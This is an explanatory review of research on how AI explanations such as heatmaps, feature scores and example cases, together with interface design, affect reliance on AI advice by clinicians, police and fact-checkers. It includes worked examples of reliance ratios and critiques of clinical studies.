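# How explanations and interface design affect professionals' use of AI advice in healthcare, policing and newsrooms

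## AI advice, explanations and how reliance is measured

Decision support software gives a prediction, ranking or recommendation while a person makes the decision. Hospitals, police forces and newsrooms now use AI systems for this, and clinicians, officers and journalists have to accept, correct or set aside the output. Developers often attach an explanation, which is information meant to tell the user why the system produced that output. Researchers study how the explanation, the display around it and when it appears change what the professional does. Much of the difficulty is in measurement, because liking a system, following it and deciding better with it are different things, and a study that measures one may not show the others.

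A typical medical example is the chest X-ray classifier described by Damar and Yaman (2026) in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*. It runs routinely in the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. The system scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100, including fracture and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A score above 50 counts as positive, and the software marks the suspected location with an overlay on the image. The emergency physician can see the scores and overlays in the ordinary image viewer, typically about four minutes after the X-ray, and decides on the patient's care.

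Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia use burglary forecasting software called SKALA. According to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*, the software combines records of past burglaries (place, time and method) with public data on buildings, infrastructure and social conditions. It then calculates which residential areas are most likely to have burglaries in the near future, so that police can be there. All district police authorities in the state were to receive the forecasts from the start of 2021.

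In a newsroom, an AI tool might score each sentence in the transcript of a parliamentary debate for how likely it is to contain a factual claim worth checking, then list the sentences with the highest scores first. A fact-checker works down the list and chooses which claims to check.

These tools differ in workflow placement, meaning when in the task the advice arrives and which person or screen it reaches. The X-ray output informs a judgement that the physician is making anyway. The burglary forecast can shape a patrol plan before any officer leaves the station. A sentence near the bottom of the claim list may never be read by a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, groups the medical arrangements into three modes: the AI as assistant or second reader, the AI as a sorter that allocates cases, and "propose-and-verify",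 where the AI drafts something and a professional checks and signs it.

### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap (some papers write "saliency map") is an image overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the model's output. The commercial tool in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* returns a heatmap or a greyscale map, together with a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings. A heatmap shows which regions mattered, but not what about them mattered. A bright patch over the upper lung could mean that the model responded to the edge of a collapsed lung, or to the drain a doctor had already put in to treat one. Some overlays on scans are not heatmaps in this sense. Developers train some detectors to output the location of a finding, so the box on the screen is part of the prediction rather than a reason for it.

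A feature attribution is a score for how much an input, such as age or location, pushed the output up or down. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, highlighted the words that counted for or against the AI's verdict, using three strengths of highlighting. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, showed participants the main factors behind a predicted crime hotspot, each with a percentage. The factors came from a list that included historical crime data, geography and weather.

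One common family of methods computes such scores by changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. LIME, the method that Schemmer and colleagues used, makes many altered copies of a case (such as a review with random words deleted), runs the model on each, and fits a simple sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A word's score is the number it adds to the sum. The scores therefore describe the sum, and the model may work quite differently. Suppose a burglary model gives an area a risk of 0.8 if there was a recent burglary *and* there is a motorway exit nearby, and 0.1 if either is missing. A sum fitted to the four possible combinations, weighted equally, gives each factor a score of 0.35. An officer who reads those scores would reasonably infer that without the motorway exit the risk would be 0.45, but the model would give 0.1. Another problem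 is that a review with many words deleted may resemble nothing in the model's training data. And because the deletions are random, a second run can produce somewhat different scores.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have to differ for the output to change, such as "without the motorway exit, this area would not be on the list." For the two-factor model above, that sentence is more accurate than the attribution. But a case usually has many counterfactuals and a display has room for only one or two, so someone has to choose which to show. A counterfactual also describes only the model, so this one doesn't show that closing the exit would prevent burglaries.

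Other displays show past cases similar to the current one, by a measure the developer chooses, and leave the user to reason by analogy. Mehrotra and colleagues' explanations included one such case from police records, with a note of where officers had caught the offenders.

Written reasons explain the advice in sentences, and it matters a good deal how those sentences are produced. Mehrotra and colleagues filled in a fixed template, with slots for the confidence score, the factors and the similar case. A language model can instead compose the text freely. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which also used hotel reviews, had ChatGPT explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive, with the verdict already in the prompt. ChatGPT was justifying an answer it had been given, and would presumably have justified the opposite answer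 if asked. Its text does not show how a classifier reached its output. In every format, a right prediction can come with a wrong explanation, and the other way round, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

All of these are local explanations, which concern one output for one case. A global explanation describes how the system works or performs in general, for example that an X-ray tool misses nodules more often than pneumothoraces, or that a forecast depends mostly on last month's burglaries. Schemmer and colleagues make the same distinction.

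### Trust, reliance and two biases

Trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier research on automation, roughly the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person follows the advice. People can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A physician may also think highly of an X-ray tool and still overrule it on a particular film.

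Stated trust is the trust a person reports in a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked for agreement, on a seven-point scale, with four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Mehrotra and colleagues used a meter from −100 (complete distrust) to +100 (complete trust) in each round. Such questions are easy to ask, which may partly explain why they are the most common measure. Of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 used a measure that compares a clinician's trust or reliance with what was correct (a study could use several). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI was 0.43, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation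 in behaviour. This is far too little for either measure to replace the other.

Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires the person to tell the two apart in each case.

The term "over-reliance" describes what happened in a case without specifying the cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own checking. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that agrees with what one already thinks. For example, a physician might send home a patient with a pneumothorax after an AI tool reported none. She may have glanced at the output and never studied the edges of the lungs, or she may have studied them, thought they looked clear, and welcomed the output as a second opinion. The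 second explanation does not necessarily involve bias, because agreement from an independent reader is real evidence. She is biased if she counts the tool's agreement but dismisses its disagreement. The patient's file looks the same either way, so to tell which happened, a researcher needs to know what she thought before she saw the output.

### The two reliance ratios

The simplest behavioural measures count how often people go along with the AI. Raees and Papangelis describe the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. For numerical judgements, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures on a continuous scale how far people move towards the AI's estimate. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia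 at 20%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that counting how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice does not distinguish reliance from coincidence. If a physician sees a fracture that the tool also flags, her final answer matches the correct advice, but she would have given it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* followed this order with six intensive-care doctors, who recorded a first answer for each X-ray, saw the AI's heatmap, and then recorded a final answer.

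With both answers on file, Schemmer and colleagues keep only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compute two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

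Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each.

A hypothetical example shows why measuring reliance takes two numbers. Of 100 yes/no cases, the person and the AI are both right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. We assume people never change an answer the AI agrees with. The table shows what happens to these cases under two displays, one with only the advice and one that adds an explanation.

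| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Bare advice | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | right (switches) | 12 | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong (does not switch) | 8 | 4 |
| right | wrong | right (holds firm) | 7 | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong (gives way) | 3 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | 10 |

The person ends with 79 correct answers both with the bare advice (60 + 12 + 7) and with the explanation (60 + 16 + 3). Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss that the explanation raised relative AI reliance from 60% to 80% and lowered relative self-reliance from 70% to 30%.

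The person has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. Before, she switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 30% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 30 points. Afterwards the figures are 80% and 70%, a gap of 10. She is mostly just following the AI more often, and because it is right in two disagreements out of three, the extra correct switches offset the extra wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) presents a method for separately measuring the loss from following the AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns of its own data that a higher total of appropriate reliance is not by itself evidence that people discriminate better.

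The makeup of the 21 errors also differs between the two displays. The person gave up a right answer to follow wrong AI advice three times with the bare display and seven times with the explanation. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically, and it is hard to disagree if the cases are patients.

Then there is the comparison with the AI alone, which gets 80 right. The person alone gets 70. So both displays help the person, and both leave the pair one case short of what the AI would have managed without her. Someone who always sided with the right party in a disagreement would reach 90. Schemmer and colleagues make this comparison their formal test: they speak of appropriate reliance only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. By that standard neither display passes. (Most other authors use the term for the case-by-case behaviour,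 so a paper that reports "no appropriate reliance" may or may not mean that people followed bad advice.)

The ratios leave out every case in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. Here that excludes the ten cases where both are wrong, which are the ones where confirmation bias would do harm. Other researchers include them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten use an older one, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Under the older definition, the person with the bare advice over-relies in 13 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, or 65%. Under the newer one, it is 3 of 10, or 30%. Over-reliance rates from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which cases each denominator includes. The denominators can also be small. Relative self-reliance here is based on ten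 cases, so a single change of mind moves it by ten percentage points.

### What experiments and field studies can each show

In a vignette experiment, professionals judge written or pictured cases outside their normal work. The researcher decides who sees which display, ideally at random, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the display. The researcher also knows the right answers and can make sure that the AI is wrong often enough to be informative. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, so it would have been wrong on about two of the 16 reviews that each participant judged, but they selected the reviews so that it was wrong on eight.

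That selection has a price. People who notice that a tool fails every second time have grounds for suspicion that a better tool at work would not give them, and people who meet a rare error after months of good service may well behave differently again. The order of events can be artificial as well. In Raees and Papangelis's sample, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer before they saw any advice, whereas at work the output is often on the screen from the start. Cases on paper are thinner than real ones. Damar and Yaman's physician read the X-rays without the patient's history, laboratory results or earlier images, which isolates the skill of reading an image and, as they say themselves, does not reconstruct emergency practice. (He also never saw the AI's output, so their comparison shows where the two readers' errors differ, and cannot show what a physician would do with the advice.)

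A further weakness is that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers. Professionals are scarce and sometimes unwilling to take part. Mehrotra and colleagues found serving Dutch police officers hesitant and recruited 12 retired ones, about three for each of their four displays. The officers had three minutes per round and gained or lost ten points per answer, so a mistake had milder consequences than a badly placed patrol would.

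A field study examines professionals at their workplace through observation, interviews or records of use. It can show what an experiment rules out by design, such as whether anyone opens the output, who passes it on to whom, how long people spend checking it, and whether a manager asks questions after an override. It can also run long enough for researchers to see habits form. Some studies in real care also measure patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues mention a randomised trial of decision support for asthma that counted exacerbations. The trial also shows that random assignment is possible in the workplace, though it is uncommon.

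Without random assignment, a field study cannot easily establish what caused a change. If a ward's decisions improve after a tool is introduced, the cause may be the training that came with it or a new head of department. Interviews depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. Usage logs lack some of the data needed to calculate the reliance ratios, because an entry of "accepted" does not show whether a physician changed her mind or had already reached the same view.

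The right answer may also be unavailable. Damar and Yaman could check each X-ray against a CT scan taken within four hours, but they still had to decide whether "possible" in a radiologist's report counted as a finding (they counted it). Whether a claim deserves a fact-check is partly an editorial judgement. For crime forecasts, Mehrotra and colleagues argue that a hotspot can never be proven correct in real life because that would require complete information about every area, so they stipulated which hotspots were correct. Patrols make forecasts even harder to check, because if officers patrol a predicted hotspot and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented a burglary.

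## Heatmaps, feature scores and example cases in clinical decisions

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation only by comparing clinicians who see the AI's answer alone with clinicians who also see an explanation. Many studies instead compare AI plus explanation with no AI, so any gain may come entirely from the answer. Researchers who isolated the explanation's effect have mostly found that heatmaps do little to improve the accuracy of clinicians' decisions. Explanations in clinical terms and displays of similar cases have done somewhat better, but fewer studies have tested them.

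### What a heatmap added for neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the two by asking for three answers per case. Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training as residents, looked at brain MRI scans of patients with a glioma, a type of brain tumour. They had to decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, which is grade IV and the most aggressive kind, or a glioma of grade II or III. Each surgeon first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw a heatmap and could revise again. There were 25 scans, and the AI was right on 22 of them. (Six surgeons stopped before the end.)

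The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad. Simple saliency methods calculate, for each point in the scan, how much the model's output would change if that point became very slightly brighter, and the resulting maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad makes many maps, adding different random noise to the scan each time, and averages them to cancel out much of the speckle. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 methods because it reflected the model's decision process most accurately in their tests, so this was a fairly generous test of heatmaps.

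The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The gain from the AI's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain from the heatmap was not (p = 0.35). Even with both, the surgeons did not significantly outperform the AI, which scored 88% by itself.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often the surgeon and the AI were right or wrong together, over 759 decisions:

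| | Surgeon alone | With the AI's answer | With the heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Only the AI right | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Only the surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The AI's answer changed 44 decisions, 36 for the better and eight for the worse. Relative AI reliance was 38% (36 of 94), and relative self-reliance was 84% (42 of 50). These surgeons were reluctant to change their decisions, and their usual mistake with the advice was rejecting it when it was right.

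In 58 decisions, surgeons had rejected correct AI advice before seeing the heatmap. If the heatmap had helped them recognise good advice, they should have accepted it in a good share of those cases, but they did so in six. Across all decisions, surgeons changed 13 after seeing the heatmap, nine for the better and four for the worse.

The averages are per surgeon. Pooled over all decisions, the figures in the table are 82.5%, 86.2% and 86.8%, so the gain from the AI's answer is smaller and the gain from the heatmap is about the same.

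Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order is a weakness. Someone who has already answered twice may be reluctant to change their answer when asked a third time, so the heatmap might have had more effect if it had appeared with the AI's answer.

The surgeons' comments suggest another reason for the result. Some liked the heatmap for finding lesions that are easy to miss, and as a cross-check when they disagreed with the AI. But a location was not enough to verify the AI's answer. One surgeon wondered whether a bright region marked the dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue was not highlighted. Another wanted to know why regions that were plainly not tumour were bright. The heatmap did not show what feature it marked or how that feature related to the tumour grade, so the surgeons had to guess at the AI's reasoning.

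Surgeons also differed in how often they wanted explanations. Before each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked the surgeon whether they wanted to see it, then showed it regardless of the answer. Of the 35 surgeons, 23 said yes in fewer than 30% of cases and seven in more than 70%. Surgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when the AI had disagreed with them.

The surgeons' average stated trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw figures for the AI's performance on test cases. It was 6.6 after they had worked through the scans with answers and heatmaps. Here the global explanation, the performance figures, did more for trust than the local one, the heatmaps. The comparison was not quite fair, because the figures always came first and nobody saw the heatmaps without them.

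### When the model is systematically wrong

While the neurosurgeons had an AI that was usually right, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, also tested deliberately biased models to find out whether explanations would help clinicians notice the bias. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital inpatients in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations, which marked regions on an image, and 231 to see predictions without explanations. Each participant worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways).

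Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw a biased model's predictions. Explanations did not mitigate the harm from the biased model. The 4.4-point gain is the combined effect of predictions and explanations, so it cannot all be attributed to the explanations.

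A clinician can look at a heatmap that shows a model's mistake and still miss it. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia whenever a patient looks old on the X-ray, because many of the old patients in its training data had pneumonia. It detects age from thin bones, so the heatmap is bright over the ribs. In principle, a physician could spot the error from this, since no physician diagnoses pneumonia from ribs. But the ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a blurred patch over a few ribs also covers lung, and a physician who has pneumonia in mind will see it as a patch on the lung.

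An AI can also produce a strange heatmap when its prediction is right. Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons in their study to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. Among the four examples illustrated, the heatmap for one correct prediction had an average rating of 3.1, while the heatmap for an incorrect one averaged 6.7. Jin and colleagues chose the examples to show the range of ratings, and they raise a doubt about the recorded diagnosis in the second case, so these two cases don't show how often this happens. But they do show why a clinician with some experience of heatmaps might disregard an odd one.

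Some clinicians may barely look at AI explanations. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in their systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour concludes that developers still have a lot to do to build better explanation tools. They surely do, but better explanations of single cases may not be enough. If a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old patients, each prediction may look reasonable on its own, because old patients do get pneumonia. The bias is a pattern across patients. Once someone has discovered it, a global explanation, such as a plain warning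 that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, would give the physician a reason for doubt that no heatmap of one patient's chest can give.

In a mammogram experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so faults in a heatmap algorithm cannot explain the result.

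### Showing the heatmap before the answer

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the order and showed the heatmap first. The participants were 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each looked for fractures and other abnormalities in three hand or arm examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21. For each image, they answered without AI help, then saw a heatmap and answered again. After answering for all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's verdict on it (pathology or no pathology, with a confidence percentage) and answered a final time.

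The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which is also the most common method in Ud Din and colleagues' review. It works on a late layer of the network, where the image is reduced to a coarse grid and each part of the layer responds to a visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by its influence on the output, adds up the weighted responses in each square of the grid, and stretches the result over the original image. This produces a smooth patch with little detail, and a hairline fracture can be far narrower than one grid square.

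Rainey and colleagues wanted to know how people respond to a poor system, and they had one. Their AI had performed well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table gives the accuracy of the participants' answers, in per cent:

| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations where the AI was right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Examinations where the AI was wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
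| Students, all examinations | 49.9 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| Qualified radiographers, all examinations | 57.4 | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Across all participants and examinations, accuracy barely changed after the heatmap (from 52.2% to 52.8%), then rose to 60.6% after the verdict. The students did worse after the heatmap, while the qualified radiographers stayed level. Accuracy fell most clearly in examinations that contained an abnormality. With the two groups weighted equally, it went from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict. Rainey and colleagues write in their discussion that the heatmap lowered accuracy whether or not the AI was right, a stronger claim than their figures support.

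Some of the confusion probably arose because the participants did not yet know what the AI had concluded. A bright patch on the wrist could mark a suspected fracture or the region that most influenced the AI's conclusion that nothing was wrong.

The jump in accuracy at the last step suggests that participants were at least partly following the AI's verdict. They might also have improved without any AI, because the first two answers concerned single images and the last concerned a whole examination, and a fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another. But extra views alone should also have raised accuracy where the AI was wrong, and there it fell from 58.8% to 57.5%.

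Students reported changing their minds in 23.5% of responses after a heatmap, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers, and in 32.7% after a verdict, compared with 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points over the whole sequence, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3.

Both groups' answers became more accurate between the beginning and the end, but their average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. Measuring only trust would have made the display look like a failure.

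About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone and only 3% a diagnostic workstation. These conditions differ from those at work and may help explain why the participants' unaided accuracy was close to chance. The heatmap and the verdict would probably rank in the same order in a radiology department, but the absolute numbers are a poor guide to performance there.

### Feature scores and the cost of detail

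Heatmaps suit images. For inputs such as age, temperature or a blood test, the usual display is a list of feature scores. These are commonly calculated with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model puts the risk of pneumonia at 10% for a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen, 30% with fever alone, 20% with low oxygen alone, and 70% with both. For a patient with both, the display has to divide the extra 60 percentage points between fever and low oxygen.

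SHAP averages each finding's effect over the possible orders. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it comes second (from 20 to 70), so its score is 35. Low oxygen adds 10 or 40, so its score is 25. The scores sum to the full increase of 60 points. But like the scores for the burglary forecast, they don't separately show the effect of the combination, which accounts for half of the increase. Without the fever, the model's estimate would drop by 50 points, although fever's score is 35.

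Clinicians seem to like feature scores. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), included in Ud Din and colleagues' review, ten clinicians compared several kinds of explanation for predictions of whether a patient would need hospital care. They preferred SHAP feature scores in 58% of cases, but they agreed with the AI 86% of the time whatever the explanation, which Bergomi and colleagues interpreted as uncritical acceptance. High agreement is not a problem in itself if the AI is usually right, but this study included cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

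More explanation can also make clinicians' decisions worse. Ud Din and colleagues report that Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians AI advice on breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation. The simplest display showed only the AI's suggestion. Others added confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location, or more elaborate maps with confidence scores. As the detail increased, clinicians found the display harder to understand, trusted the AI no more, and became less accurate than with the suggestion alone. The reason may simply be that interpreting three pieces of information about the AI leaves a clinician with less attention for the patient, although an elaborate map can also make a wrong answer look well founded.

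The look of a heatmap also matters. In an experiment with 16 clinicians, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that maps from a lower layer of the network, in traditional colours, led to higher accuracy than maps from a higher layer. Natali and colleagues (2023) tested coloured saliency maps on 16 orthopaedists and found no gain over the AI's prediction alone. Both samples are so small that a second study could easily produce different results.

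### Similar cases and counterfactual images

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations, which show clinicians past cases or counterfactuals, have given the most consistently positive results. They suspect this is because examples give clinicians something to compare, which takes deliberate thought, while anyone can glance passively at a highlighted region. They may well be right, but the evidence is thinner than their wording suggests.

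The strongest comparison of counterfactual images with heatmaps comes from Mertes and colleagues (2022), who randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanations for an AI's reading of medical images. One group saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the original altered just enough to flip the AI's answer, so the viewer can compare the two. The system made these with a pair of neural networks trained against each other to produce realistic pictures. The other two groups saw heatmaps, one from LIME and the other from a method that traces the output back through the layers of the network. The people who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction.

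But the participants were not medical experts, as the title of Mertes and colleagues' paper makes clear, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. Someone who cannot read a scan learns a great deal from seeing what it would look like without the disease. A study of lay people can't show whether the advantage over a heatmap would be smaller or larger for radiologists. It could shrink or disappear, because radiologists already know what a scan without the disease looks like. It could also grow, because they can spot when the altered image changes something irrelevant, such as the edge of the picture.

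The evidence from clinicians comes mainly from one research group. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases in place of an overlay that justified the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and the benefit was mostly among specialists. In a second study (2025), they tested a "judicial" format, which presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side, with ten clinicians. The clinicians were more accurate than with the ordinary single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

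Besides explaining the AI's advice, the first display gives readers extra medical evidence, which would be useful even if it came from a textbook, and the second makes them consider that the AI may be wrong. These extra effects make it harder to conclude that readers decided better because they understood the AI, though this doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants better decisions.

A past case can also mislead, because the system picks it by some measure of similarity, and two scans can be alike in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the patient's size or the make of the scanner. Gallée and colleagues (2024) tested a related display that showed six clinicians typical examples (prototypes) and scores for clinical attributes. The clinicians' confidence rose whether the AI was correct or incorrect.

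### Explanations in clinical terms

The neurosurgeons wanted to know what the bright regions meant. Dermatology researchers have tried to answer that question on the screen, with explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason about a lesion. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions in two phases, one with the AI's predictions alone and one with explanations added, so comparing the phases isolates the effect of the explanations.

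The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a dermatologist catches and the share of harmless lesions she correctly clears. It was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with the explanations, a small but statistically significant gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since anyone who judges a limited number of lesions will score slightly differently the second time. Practice might also account for part of the gain if the phase with explanations came later.

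Several groups have tested different explanations for AI advice on prostate MRI, which allows a rough comparison between formats. Gulum and colleagues (2024) asked ten radiologists to assess heatmaps and similar overlays for detecting prostate lesions. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the radiologists rated the overlays poorly for trust, understanding and usefulness, mainly because they marked the wrong spots. An earlier experiment by the same group found no improvement in detection. Hamm and colleagues (2023) built an interactive tool that explained its output using recognised clinical concepts. Their seven radiologists understood and trusted the tool, and they became more accurate at scoring lesions on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks.

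The studies used different models and designs, and seven readers is a very small sample, so they don't establish that clinical concepts work and heatmaps do not. If the first AI was worse at finding lesions, radiologists would have disliked its explanations in any format.

Clinicians also rate such explanations highly in settings that resemble practice. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested an AI for ultrasound scans of fetal growth with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. Its explanations showed outlines of the anatomical structures in the scan and comments on image quality. The clinicians judged them useful about three times out of four, though these ratings don't show how much the explanations changed their measurements.

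Regardless of these samples, an explanation in clinical terms has the advantage that a clinician can check it. If the AI marks a region and labels it an irregular border, a dermatologist can look and decide whether she agrees. She may be wrong, but she knows what to look for. With a bare heatmap, she first has to guess why the region is highlighted, and she may well guess a reason that makes the AI's answer seem sensible.

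### Why some studies find a benefit and others do not

Counting positive studies may overstate how much explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and they class 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. They class Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came before anyone saw a heatmap, as Ud Din and colleagues note elsewhere in their review. The other 22 positive studies may include more cases like this, but the number is unknown.

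In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But the radiologists had already seen every image once, and the heatmaps gave them the AI's view of where a tumour was, which they had not had in any form during the first reading. Either the repeat reading or the added information about location could have improved speed and accuracy, even if the heatmaps explained nothing.

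Results also depend on whether the AI in a study is ever wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases with correct advice, which they list as a limitation. If the advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise accuracy, including a persuasive display that conveys no useful information.

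A study with no wrong AI advice cannot distinguish a heatmap that helps surgeons judge the advice from one that only persuades them to accept it. In the neurosurgeons' case, they still disagreed with the AI in 100 decisions after seeing its answer, and the AI was right in 58 of those. If the heatmap had persuaded them to give in every time, they would have corrected 58 decisions and spoiled 42, for a net gain of 16, or about two percentage points. If the researchers had tested only the scans that the AI got right, giving in every time would have corrected the same 58 decisions and spoiled none. Surgeons who could use the heatmap to tell when the AI was right would also have corrected 58 and spoiled none, even with the wrong advice included, and only that result would mean that the explanation had worked.

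Part of the conflict between positive and null results comes from the choice of comparison and cases. The rest probably reflects the content of the explanations, though this is a guess from a handful of studies on different diseases. The dermatology study made the right comparison and still found a gain, and its explanations gave clinicians something they could check against the lesion. Jin and colleagues also made the right comparison, but their heatmaps marked a location that surgeons could not interpret. A direct test would have the same clinicians use the same AI with both kinds of explanation, and Ud Din and colleagues note that such comparisons are rare.

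The literature as a whole is weak. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 (65%) had ten or fewer participants. Ud Din and colleagues rate eight of the 51 (15.7%) at low risk of bias. (Their counts for low, moderate and high risk add up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice.) The rating depends a good deal on sample size, since any study with fewer than ten clinicians counts as high risk. A study can be rated low risk without measuring decisions. One of the eight is a questionnaire in which 97 clinicians found heatmaps understandable and trustworthy. Another tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated their own understanding, which is a good reason to discount the questionnaire's results.

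Ud Din and colleagues report results on clinicians' diagnoses for three of the eight low-risk studies. The heatmap did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, and the clinicians who assessed breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed. The third study followed 45 emergency physicians who read chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia during routine care, and they did not change their diagnoses in response to the AI and its heatmaps. The low-risk studies therefore include no case in which an explanation made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. The best evidence for counterfactual images, the study by Mertes and colleagues, is also among the eight, but its participants were not clinicians.

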